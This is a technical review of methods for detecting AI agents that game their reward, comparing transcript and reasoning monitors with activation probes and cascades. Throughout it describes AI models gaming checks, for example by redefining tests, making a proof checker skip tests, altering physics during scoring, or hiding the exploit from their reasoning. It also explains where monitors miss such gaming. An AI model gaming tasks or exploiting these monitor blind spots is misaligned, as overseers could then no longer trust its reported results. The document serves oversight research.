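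Showing the monitor several attempts together may improve detection. Kezendirane cites earlier work on the Patronus dataset in which the best model's detection rate rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare episodes. A laboratory could do the same because it often has many attempts at the same task, though each added episode increases the amount to read.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on much longer records. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 episodes in which agents worked on machine-learning research. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and only one of those commands is part of an exploit. Each monitor had to list the commands used to game the task.

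Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73% of the exploit commands, and 70% of the commands it listed were part of an exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many, 69%, but only 55% of the commands it listed were part of an exploit. The open model GLM-5.2 found 33%.

Even an imperfect list could save reviewers a lot of time, because they could start with a few commands instead of reading hundreds. A review would then be worthwhile at a lower probability of gaming. But every episode in HackBench contains gaming, so the results don't show how many commands a monitor would list in an honest episode.

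Detecting exploits may also be easier in the benchmark than in practice. In 128 of the 169 episodes, a language model inserted the exploit into an honest transcript and adjusted the later outputs to match. The other 41 were natural, but Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for human checking, so the benchmark excludes any natural exploit that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

### Telling gaming from honest failure

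The honest cases in a test can be too easy as well. Kezendirane deliberately made them hard by comparing exploits with honest failures in his delivery-records task. An agent's visible score was the share of orders in its chosen scope that it had marked complete. It could raise the score by removing difficult orders from the scope or by marking orders complete without the required evidence. An honest agent could also get a high score by recording the wrong quantities.

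He labeled each episode with a replay that checked whether the agent had used either trick, then undid the trick to see whether the score fell. Of the 60 episodes by a small Llama agent, 14 contained an attempted exploit and 35 were honest failures.

A narrow prompt named the two forbidden actions and defined gaming as only those, while a broad prompt defined it as any action that raised the visible score without real progress. The next table gives the results when the monitors read the full action log plus a list of relevant changes to the records. The AUROC compares the exploits with the 29 honest failures whose visible score exceeded their real progress.

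| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow prompt | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt affected how often the 8B monitor flagged, but hardly improved its ability to separate the two groups. Gemini separated them better with either prompt. It was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 clean episodes while the 8B model completed 2. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that skill at the task made Gemini a better monitor.

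Gemini falsely flagged one of 35 honest failures, a rate of about 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 15%. If the monitor flagged honest episodes in the invented laboratory at a rate within that interval, and caught 9 of every 14 gamed ones, its precision would be about 39% at the lowest rate and about 4% at the highest.

More evidence didn't always help. Without the list of changes, the small monitor with the narrow prompt caught 10 exploits and flagged 10 honest failures. With the list, it caught 13 exploits but flagged 20 honest failures. For Gemini with the broad prompt, adding the list reduced catches from 11 to 9 and false flags from 3 to 1.

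The two fixed rules caught every known exploit because they use almost the same definitions as the labels, so they are a poor test of general detection. They are still a sensible first choice for any exploit someone has already described. A text monitor is most valuable for exploits that no rule covers.

Kezendirane tested that with an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts named. The agent added easy orders from outside the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders it completed. Gemini flagged none of the 5 scripted examples, and none of 25 more in a repeat test, even with the broad prompt, yet its explanations usually described the extra orders correctly. Anyone who read them could have noticed the exploit, but the low scores would have kept the episodes out of the review queue.

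The small monitor, reading the plain action log, flagged all 25 examples in the repeat test and none of the 25 honest look-alikes. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, such as the agent removing required orders. When it also received the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 look-alikes. Its perfect result with the log alone may therefore depend on details of these scripted episodes, and its explanations would have misled reviewers.

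### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript might not contain the evidence that separates gaming from honest work. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system that also records what happens outside the agent's view, such as which files the scoring program received and where the final score came from. For comparison, they gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the result. It classified 36.4% of episodes correctly. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the gamed episodes and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones.

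A transcript can mislead reviewers about which action produced a passing score. In one example from a theorem-proving task, an agent edited a stored build file, but that file never reached the scoring program. The agent also changed its submitted proof so that the checker skipped an essential test, and this change produced the passing score. Both edits appear in the transcript, but a record of what the scoring program used would show which one affected the score.

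Zheng and colleagues conclude that transcripts don't contain enough information for reliable detection. Missing information can explain accuracy close to 50%, but the model's accuracy was 36.4%, which is below chance. It flagged honest episodes more often than gamed ones, which suggests that it detected a real difference but misinterpreted it. The honest episodes may have looked unusually suspicious, since people had selected and adjudicated them for a study of reward gaming. The model may also have used a different definition of gaming from the annotators. The sample was small, apparently 40 episodes of each kind, so chance may have made the result look worse.

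The full system was 96% accurate on the runs it judged, but it gave no verdict on 18 of the 144 runs. Counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to 84%. The two tests also used different sets of runs, and some of the honest runs in the full test were the tasks' own reference solutions. The gap between 36% and 96% therefore overstates what the extra records add.

The extra records don't replace reading the agent's work. In a robotics task, an agent submitted a program that rewrote the physics model during scoring and made the robot's parts almost weightless. The agent's actions were ordinary edits to its own file, so the structural checks found no violation. A language model identified the exploit by reading the submitted code and its edit history.

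The monitor's ability can't explain all the disagreement between these studies. Zheng and colleagues say they used Claude Opus 5 for the model calls in their evaluation, and the same model came first on HackBench. But the studies used very different material. Quan and colleagues mostly used short responses, many written by models as deliberate examples of gaming, and the exploit was usually visible in the text. Kezendirane used a simple simulated office in which the log recorded every relevant action. The BenchShield episodes came from public benchmark runs, and the annotators could consult the grader's source code and reward records, which the transcript-only model didn't receive.

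A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by giving its monitor the grader's code and the scoring record along with the transcript. Kezendirane's results are a reason to test each addition, especially with a small monitor. The test set should contain honest failures and long episodes from the laboratory's own tasks.

### Testing how early the reasoning is sufficient

If the written reasoning never mentions the exploit, a developer can still measure how much reasoning the model needed. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which is unrelated to the Patronus dataset of the same name. It relies on the observation that a model usually games a task because the exploit is easier than the real solution, so a gaming model should be able to pass the checker after only a small part of its reasoning.

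The test cuts off the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and records how often the answers pass. The score is the area under the curve of pass rate against the share of reasoning kept. If the cuts are evenly spaced, this is roughly the average pass rate. The next table gives invented pass rates for two episodes.

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
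|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed episode | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Honest episode | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

This area describes a single episode and serves as its suspicion score, so it is unrelated to the AUROC.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on problems with planted loopholes. On mathematics problems, they report that it improved detection by more than 65% over their strongest reasoning monitor, a model with 72 billion parameters. On coding problems, it improved detection by more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter monitor. These gains are for gaming that the reasoning doesn't mention, where reasoning monitors are weakest.

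A model can also score high without gaming because it finds the task easy or remembers the answer from its training data, so it makes sense to compare its scores with those it got before the training that may have taught it to game. The test would miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as an honest solution, because the score would be low.

The method also needs more access than a text monitor does, because the developer must be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning and run the checker on every new answer. With 10 cuts and 5 answers at each, one episode requires 50 extra answers. This is practical for a single mathematics problem but harder for an agent that reasons between hundreds of commands, because every restart would also have to restore the files and programs as they were at that moment.

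## Activations and written reasoning compared at equal false-alarm rates

Most of the results so far come from separate studies of probes and text monitors, each with its own model, tasks and definition of gaming, so a recall of 92% in one study and 73% in another doesn't show which detector is better. A fair comparison requires both detectors to score the same labelled episodes.

A fair comparison also requires the activation probe and the text monitor to read at the same point. A probe that reads activations from the final answer has information that a monitor of the reasoning alone lacks, so Gao compares a probe with a text baseline that receives everything visible when the probe reads. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues warn of a less obvious advantage in tests that hide the start of a model's reasoning from the detectors.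 The later activations still carry information about the hidden text, so a probe can partly recover what the text monitor never received.

Recall can be compared only at the same FPR, since any detector can raise its recall by flagging more. A study should also report compute, because a text monitor can often gain accuracy from a larger model or from several answers per episode. It should also report what information each detector was given. If a probe trains on thousands of examples of an exploit and the text monitor gets only a general description of gaming, the result measures the value of the examples as well as the activations.

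### How the higher AUROC can catch less

The table gives points on the ROC curves of two invented detectors. Detector A's scores for honest and gamed episodes follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.90. Detector B gives 60% of gamed episodes a higher score than any honest one, but its scores for the other 40% have the same distribution as its scores for honest episodes. Its recall at an FPR of $f$ is therefore $0.6 + 0.4f$, and its AUROC is 0.80.

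| FPR | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of detector A (AUROC 0.90) | 22% | 30% | 57% | 70% | 83% |
| Recall of detector B (AUROC 0.80) | 60% | 60% | 62% | 64% | 68% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 7%. Detector B could be a text monitor that detects gaming whenever the model writes down its plan and misses it otherwise. At an FPR of 1%, each detector would send the invented laboratory 990 false flags a week. A would also catch about 300 gamed episodes a week, and B about 600.

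Real detectors can also have a higher AUROC but catch less at a low false-alarm rate. On the programming problems, the probe that Wong and colleagues trained on deception data had a slightly higher AUROC than their text monitor Qwen3-235B, 0.84 against 0.82. But the probe caught 51% of gamed responses at an FPR of 9.6%, while the text monitor caught 67% at 3.5%. A stricter threshold can't raise a probe's recall, so the probe would catch at most 51% at an FPR of 3.5%. The test sets had 1,119 and 1,577 responses, and the small difference in AUROC could be chance, but the difference in recall is large. In a more extreme case, a probe for prompt injection that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms.

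### What activations can add in theory

A model computes its activations from the text it has processed. Write $O$ for all of that text, $A$ for the activations and $Y$ for whether the episode is gamed. Since $A$ is a fixed function of $O$, Gao points out that

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The left side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ once $O$ is known. It is zero because an ideal reader with the text and the model's weights could compute the activations and apply any probe to them. The best possible detector using the activations therefore can't outperform the best possible detector using the text.

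But no real monitor reads ideally. A transcript may contain enough evidence to determine whether an episode is gamed, but that evidence may be too hard for a given monitor to extract, and the activations may give a probe the same evidence in a more convenient form. In Wong and colleagues' programming problems, each answer contains everything needed to label it, and a program that runs the code does so automatically, yet Qwen3-235B missed a third of the gamed answers. When a probe does better on the same answers, that is evidence that the activations are easier to read, not that they hold information missing from the text.

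Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study a monitor that reads the prompt $X$ and the reasoning $Z$. They ask how much the reasoning improves the accuracy of an ideal monitor that already has the prompt. This improvement, $\delta$, has limits:

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

Reading a model's reasoning can't help detect gaming if the reasoning carries no information about gaming beyond what the prompt reveals. This can be true even when the model needs its reasoning to produce the output, which fits Bürger and colleagues' results on medical diagnosis.

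A second bound covers practical monitors, which fall short of the ideal in two ways. The *information gap* measures how badly a monitor predicts the output that will follow from the reasoning. The *elicitation error* measures how badly it judges an output once it has one. Together they limit the loss of accuracy:

$$\left|\text{Acc}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{practical}}\right| \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}$$

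For example, if a model writes "use the same trick as before", a monitor that can't identify the trick has an information gap. A monitor that correctly predicts that the model will redefine `run_tests()`, but classifies this as harmless, makes an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to outweigh the information gap with current models. They also show that the information gap disappears if the monitor uses the watched model to predict the output.

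Gao's result rules out any loss for a text reader, while this bound allows a large one, because they assume different readers. Gao's reader has unlimited ability and all the text that produced the activations. Anwar and colleagues' monitor doesn't receive the output, even though they assume that the output determines the label. A probe that stops at the end of the reasoning still has no more information than their ideal monitor, because the prompt and the reasoning determine its activations. A probe that continues into the answer can do better, as can a text reader who sees the answer. Their practical monitor also makes reading errors, which Gao's argument assumes don't happen.

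The bounds are too loose to predict performance when gaming is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor that labels every episode honest is 99% accurate, so the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the first formula allows a gain of up to 33 points.

### Direct comparisons on reward gaming

Wong and colleagues report figures for probes and text monitors in each of their three environments. The next table lists a probe trained on gamed responses from the environment itself, a probe trained on related public or synthetic data, and text monitors whose instructions didn't mention the loophole. The FPRs marked "about" are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

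| Environment | Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Probe, same environment | 0.983 | 92% | about 5.6% |
| | Probe, deception data | 0.84 | 51% | 9.6% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 0.909 | 87% | 4.7% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.884 | 84% | 11.1% |
| | GLM 5.1 | 0.838 | 67% | 4.2% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.820 | 67% | 3.5% |
| Medical answers | Probe, same environment | 0.911 | 88% | about 17% |
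| | Probe, sycophancy data | 0.65 | 18% | 10.4% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.694 | 14% | 3.2% |
| Biographies | Probe, same environment | 0.918 | 76% | about 3.4% |
| | Probe, hallucination data | 0.68 | 62% | 27.1% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 0.658 | 29% | 25.4% |

On the programming problems, the best probe beats the best text monitor by much less than the AUROCs suggest. It catches five more of every hundred gamed answers, at an FPR about a percentage point higher. It also learned from roughly 6,300 labelled responses, many of them examples of this exploit, while Kimi K2.5 received none. The probe trained without examples of this exploit does clearly worse than all four text monitors, so for this exploit the labelled examples mattered more than access to activations.

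On the biographies, the probe trained on the environment caught far more gaming than the text monitor, Qwen3-235B, at a much lower FPR. Even the probe trained on public hallucination data caught twice as much as the monitor at nearly the same FPR. A biography counted as gamed if it made many claims and few of them matched Wikipedia, and the monitor didn't get the Wikipedia entry. One plausible reason for the probes' advantage is that activations differ between recalling a fact and inventing one. However, the test set for the monitor and the better probe had only 93 responses, and about 34 of them were gamed.

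For the medical answers, the recall figures of 88% and 14% aren't comparable, because the probe's FPR was about five times as high. The AUROCs suggest that the probe's recall would still be higher at an equal FPR, but how much higher is unknown. Qwen3-235B's AUROC fell slightly, to 0.665, when it reasoned before scoring.

The text monitors in these tests read only answers, because Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML workshop, 2026) compares probes with a reasoning monitor on models that game coding tasks. The monitor missed gaming when the reasoning looked harmless, while linear probes on activations from the same reasoning kept a high recall. The usefulness of this result to reviewers depends on the probes' false-positive rate at that recall.

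### Predicting what a model will do next

Some comparisons test whether detectors can forecast behaviour. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would comply or refuse. This tests the same two kinds of detector on the same reasoning, though the behaviour isn't reward gaming. The probe was a logistic regression on activations at the end of each sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. The next table compares it with the best of several text classifiers on one set of requests, with reasoning of about 500 tokens. Both measures run from 0 to 100, and the second is the area under the precision-recall curve.

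| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text | Area, probe | Area, best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the higher F1 in every comparison, but F1 depends on each method's threshold. By area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the text classifier was about level with the probe for one model and ahead for another. Chan and colleagues also counted refusals as the positive class, so F1 measures how well a detector finds safe responses. Neither measure gives the recall for harmful responses at a fixed false-positive rate. The evidence for the probe is therefore strong for s1.1-7B and mixed for the other two models.

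Seven graduate students tried the same task on 60 examples and did worse than the probe. Those who first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who saw none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. A laboratory that trains its reviewers on past cases should check that the training helps.

Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks about reasoning and compared probes and other trained classifiers with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which served as the text monitor. The best trained classifier beat the best version of GPT-5.2 on six of the nine. In one task, detectors had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers restarted Qwen3-32B 50 times from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 restarts agreed. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90, even after training on a different kind of problem.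 GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in nearly every case, but Qwen3-32B stopped in only half of them.

The six wins are weaker evidence for the value of activations than they appear. One of the strongest trained classifiers, TF-IDF, counts words in the reasoning and gives more weight to the rarer ones. It uses no activations, so at least part of the advantage comes from training on labelled examples. Ivanova and colleagues also chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly, because they wanted a test for better methods. The number of wins therefore doesn't show how the methods compare on tasks in general.

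Their main measure, recall multiplied by the share of negative cases left unflagged, is also a poor guide when gaming is rare. A detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% scores 0.81, while one with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 1% scores 0.59. But in the invented laboratory, the first would have a precision of 8% and the second 38%.

Still, GPT-5.2's failure to predict stopping points fits the theory. Whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop depends on its habits, which GPT-5.2 has no good way to learn from one transcript. A probe trained on Qwen's activations can narrow this information gap. Recognising an exploit in finished code requires less knowledge of the model that wrote it, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matched the best probe on that task.

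### How much the original activations matter

If activations help a detector only by making the text easier to read, activations from a second reading of the same text should work almost as well. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on sycophancy and prompt injection. In the sycophancy task, a model read a personal dispute and decided whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt also hinted at an answer, and the detector had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The models answered in one token, with no written reasoning.

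The detector was a small set of trained weights attached to the watched model. It ran only after the exchange had ended and could use all the activations from the exchange to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Oldfield and colleagues trained one version on the original exchanges. They trained others on copies in which they had paraphrased the prompt, put the whole exchange into a single message or added a system prompt. The next table gives the AUROCs for two of the four models.

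| What the detector read | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original exchange | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Same text after an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Question to the model without any training | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The original activations beat the best altered version in every test, but by at most 0.014. Training the detector helped far more. The version that read the exchange in a single message did almost as well as the original activations. It is in effect a text monitor made by fine-tuning the watched model, so its result doesn't show that a different model would read the text equally well.

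For some unusual prompts, a paraphrase changed whether the hint had made a difference. All the detectors did worse on these prompts, but the one with the original activations often had a larger lead. An average AUROC can hide differences within such a group, and gaming that reviewers find hard to recognise might be another such group.

Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt activations by running the saved text through the original model again, and these worked nearly as well as activations recorded live. A laboratory could therefore apply a new probe to old episodes without having stored their activations, though it would have to run the original model on each episode once more.

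### Reasons to choose a probe

A probe is a good choice for an exploit that developers have already seen many times in one model, because they have examples to train it on. It can reach high recall and takes very little compute to run on every episode. It can also give early warning. Chan and colleagues found that activations after 20 sentences of reasoning could predict the safety of a response up to 50 sentences later. For a laboratory that wants to stop gaming before it happens, early warning may matter more than a few points of recall.

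Probe scores also let reviewers set a threshold for almost any FPR. DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, gave its highest score to 11% of the honest programming answers, so it couldn't meet the intended FPR of 5%. A probe may also still work when the written reasoning looks innocent, as in the ICML workshop result. Probes can have these advantages even if activations contain no information beyond the text, as long as the available text monitors miss something that a classifier needing little compute can find.

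### Reasons to choose a text monitor

Text monitors do better than probes when there are no labelled examples of the exploit, at least if the exploit is visible in the answer. On the programming problems, all four text monitors caught more exploits than the probe trained on deception data. Text monitors also work on a new model without retraining.

A text monitor can use evidence that the watched model never received, such as the grader's code or the results of hidden tests. The ceiling argument applies only to the text the activations were computed from, so a monitor with this extra evidence can do better than any probe. This advantage would be largest for gaming that is visible only in the scoring record, like the passing proof in Zheng and colleagues' theorem-proving example.

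A reviewer can also check a text monitor's explanation against the log. If the monitor quotes a line that disables a test, the reviewer can find that line and decide whether the flag is justified. If the explanation describes a command that isn't in the log, the reviewer can easily reject it. A probe score, such as 0.97, comes with no explanation to check. Some probes can report their highest-scoring token, which shows the reviewer where to start looking but not why the token is suspicious.

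The time saved by quoting a passage for reviewers can outweigh a large difference in recall. Suppose, using invented times, that a review takes half an hour without a quoted passage and ten minutes with one. Staff who could review 500 episodes a week without quotes could then review 1,500 with them. With the bell curves from the earlier calculations, a probe with a recall of 90% at an FPR of 5% puts about 416 gamed episodes in its top 500. A text monitor would need a recall of only 67% at the same FPR to put as many in its top 1,500. The two would therefore tie at equal reviewer hours, even though the probe has higher recall at equal FPR.

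### Whether the two miss the same episodes

A laboratory could also run both detectors and flag an episode if either one does. Whether this helps depends on how much their errors overlap. If detectors A and B are each set to an FPR of 0.5%, together they flag at most 1% of honest episodes. At that setting, B catches 60% of gamed episodes and A catches 22%. If A is as likely to catch the episodes B misses as any others, the pair catches 69%, compared with 60% for B alone at an FPR of 1%. If A catches only episodes that B also catches, the pair still catches 60%.

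The comparisons above report only totals for each detector, so they don't show how many gamed episodes both missed. Some indirect signs suggest that the errors differ. In the ICML workshop paper, probes caught gaming that the reasoning monitor missed. Jiang and colleagues' activation detectors ranked episodes better when combined with simple features of the finished code, though some of that gain may come from combining the detectors with each other. For targets other than gaming, Gao found that activations substantially improved detection at low false-positive rates in two of four settings.

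False alarms may overlap more, because honest failures caused many of them for both Jiang and colleagues' probe and Kezendirane's small text monitor. If both detectors mistake the same failures for gaming, reviewing only the episodes that both flag would remove few false alarms. Reviewing every episode that either one flags would then add fewer false alarms than expected, which favours the second rule.

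A laboratory can measure the overlap between the activation probe and the text monitor by running both on the same labelled episodes and counting how many gamed episodes are caught by both, by only one, or by neither. The gamed episodes should come from a random sample or from planted cases. If reviewers found them by following the text monitor's flags, the set would contain nothing that the monitor had missed, and the probe would look redundant even if it could catch gaming that the monitor misses.

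## Cheap detector first, expensive detector second

Running both a probe and a text monitor on every episode gives a laboratory the most information, but the laboratory must pay to run the text monitor each time. A *cascade* costs less because the probe scores every episode and the text monitor reads only the ones the probe sends to it.

### Which episodes the text monitor reads

The usual cascade gives the probe two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For an episode with probe score $s$, the outcome is

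$$\begin{cases} \text{no flag} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the text monitor decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe should usually be right when its score is extreme, so the text monitor reviews only the episodes with scores in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more episodes to the text monitor, which costs more.

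A *screen* keeps only the lower threshold. Every episode above it goes to the text monitor, and only the text monitor can raise a flag. This suits rare gaming, because when 99% of episodes are honest, many episodes with very high probe scores are honest too. Suppose the laboratory uses the bell-curve probe from the earlier calculations and sets $\tau_2$ so that 1% of honest episodes exceed it. Each week 726 gamed episodes and 990 honest ones score above $\tau_2$, and the two-threshold cascade sends them all straight to the reviewers. At the earlier price of 10 cents per episode, the text monitor could check those 1,716 episodes first for about \$172.

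The same probe works as a screen at a lower threshold, where its recall is 0.95 and its FPR is 0.10. It then passes on 10,850 episodes, made up of 950 of the 1,000 gamed ones and 9,900 of the 99,000 honest ones. Suppose the text monitor flags 85% of the gamed episodes it receives and 3% of the honest ones. The reviewers then get about 1,105 flags, of which about 808 are correct and 297 are false, for a precision of 73%. That is still more than twice the 500 flags they can read.

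Bayes' rule in its odds form covers both stages. With $r_1$ and $f_1$ for the probe's recall and FPR, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ for the text monitor's rates on the episodes it receives,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r_1}{f_1} \times \frac{r_2}{f_2}$$

The probe multiplies the odds by 9.5 and the text monitor by about 28, which raises them from 1:99 to about 2.7:1.

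The next table compares four designs on the laboratory's 100,000 weekly episodes, assuming that the text monitor's recall and FPR do not depend on the probe's score.

| Design | Episodes the text monitor reads | Flags | Gamed episodes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, FPR 5% | 0 | 5,850 | 900 | 15% |
| Text monitor alone | 100,000 | 3,820 | 850 | 22% |
| Two thresholds | 9,134 | 2,174 | 916 | 42% |
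| Screen | 10,850 | 1,105 | 808 | 73% |

Reviewing 500 randomly chosen flags would find about 365 gamed episodes with the screen and 211 with the two-threshold cascade. But a laboratory that could review every flag should prefer the two-threshold cascade, because it catches 109 more gamed episodes, worth \$218,000 at the earlier \$2,000 each, for about \$53,000 of extra reviews. The screen misses those 109 because the text monitor can clear episodes with very high probe scores. About 10% of the episodes above $\tau_2$ that the text monitor would clear are gamed, well over the 2.5% at which a review pays for itself. A ranking that used both scores would avoid this problem.

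### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The 73% precision depends on the text monitor wrongly flagging only 3% of the honest episodes that reach it. These episodes are unusual because the probe flagged all of them. If whatever caused the probe's false flags also affects the text monitor, the monitor's FPR will be higher on these episodes than on honest episodes in general. At an FPR of 10%, it would raise 990 false flags instead of 297, and reviewers would receive about 1,800 flags with a precision of 45%.

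This could happen even if the text monitor's overall FPR stayed at 3%. It would raise 2,970 false flags across all 99,000 honest episodes. If its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, a tenth of those flags would fall on episodes that the probe forwards. The 10% figure means that a third of them do. Honest failures could easily cause this much overlap, because they can mislead both kinds of detector. A laboratory should therefore measure the text monitor's FPR on honest episodes that the probe has forwarded, since a random sample of honest episodes would make the cascade look better than it is.

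Gamed episodes that the screen misses don't reach the text monitor, even if the monitor would have caught them. In the example, the screen clears 89,150 episodes, of which 50 are gamed. A random 5% sample of the cleared episodes, as in OpenAI's design, would cost about \$446 to read and contain only two or three gamed ones, so it is mainly useful for checking that the screen hasn't failed badly.

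### Machine costs and reviewers' time

The screen cuts the text monitor's weekly bill from \$10,000 to \$1,085. Reviewing all 1,105 flags would cost about \$55,000, so human review is still most of the expense. The number of flags depends on how accurate the final decision is, so a cascade that reproduced the text monitor's verdicts at a lower price would leave reviewers with just as much to read.

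In the table, the screen also saves human work, because both detectors must wrongly flag an honest episode before it reaches a reviewer. If all 2,970 of the text monitor's false alarms were among the episodes that the probe passes on, the laboratory would still save \$8,900 on computing, but the screen wouldn't remove any false flags. The laboratory could instead spend the original \$10,000 and use a text monitor that costs nine times as much per token, which would help reviewers if that monitor made fewer mistakes.

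Machine cost is also a poor guide to how strict the screen should be. Raising the probe's FPR from 10% to 20% would increase its recall to about 98%, and the text monitor's extra reading would cost about \$990. If the text monitor's error rates stayed the same, reviewers would get about 27 more gamed episodes and 297 more false alarms. Reviewing all of these would cost about \$16,000 in staff time. With enough reviewers this would be worthwhile, since catching the 27 gamed episodes is worth about \$54,000. With only 500 reviews a week, the laboratory would do better to find a more accurate text monitor.

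### Passing on the uncertain cases

Three studies show how cascades perform with real detectors, but none targets reward gaming. Two are about high-stakes requests, and the third is about requests for help with cyberattacks.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B. The probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and used about a millionth of the compute, not counting the compute needed to produce the activations.

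McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither should be used alone where a false positive affects a user. They considered the probes more promising as a first stage, which can tolerate an FPR of 20% to 40% because a false positive there leads only to some further computing.

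Their cascade ranks a batch of conversations by probe score, sends the ones closest to the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. They used the median because the probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the most doubtful case. They also tried sending the highest- or lowest-scoring conversations, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's instead of averaging, but these variants worked less consistently.

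With most language models, the cascade had a higher AUROC than either detector alone. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well when it read 40% of the conversations as when it read all of them. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model improved the result even though that model alone was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The exception was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor that used the most compute. The cascade came close to its performance with much less compute but didn't beat it.

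The median rule would fail badly when gaming is rare. Half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly where the two groups overlapped. In the invented laboratory, the median episode is an ordinary honest one. With the bell curves, the 10,000 episodes closest to the median would include only one or two that were gamed, while the 10,000 with the highest scores would include about 945.

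### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues used a two-threshold cascade for their cyberattack probes, with a Gemini model as the second stage. A simple version sets both thresholds at the same distance from the probe's normal threshold. They preferred to set each one independently, because false positives and missed attacks do different amounts of harm. They looked for the pairs of thresholds that gave the lowest error for each amount of compute.

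Their measure of error was a weighted average, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They chose thresholds on a validation set that contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights affected the choice. At the best threshold under those weights, flagging another 0.1% of ordinary prompts would catch another 1% of attacks, a slope of 10. The laboratory's slope was 2.5, so it can accept an increase in its false-positive rate four times as large for the same increase in its detection rate.

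By this measure, the probe alone had a test error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a cascade beat Flash with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. Sending too many prompts to Flash raised the error, presumably because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was right. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of compute, even though the comparison left out the compute Pro used for reasoning.

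The error bars were wide and most overlapped, so the evidence for lower error is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. The best operating points were also chosen using the test data, which probably makes their results look slightly better than they should. The large saving is still plausible, because a probe that can settle more than nine prompts in ten avoids nearly all of the language model's cost.

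### Predicting when a second opinion helps

A cascade that sends uncertain cases to the expensive detector helps only if that detector does better on them. It might do no better, or it might replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such failures, again from high-stakes requests.

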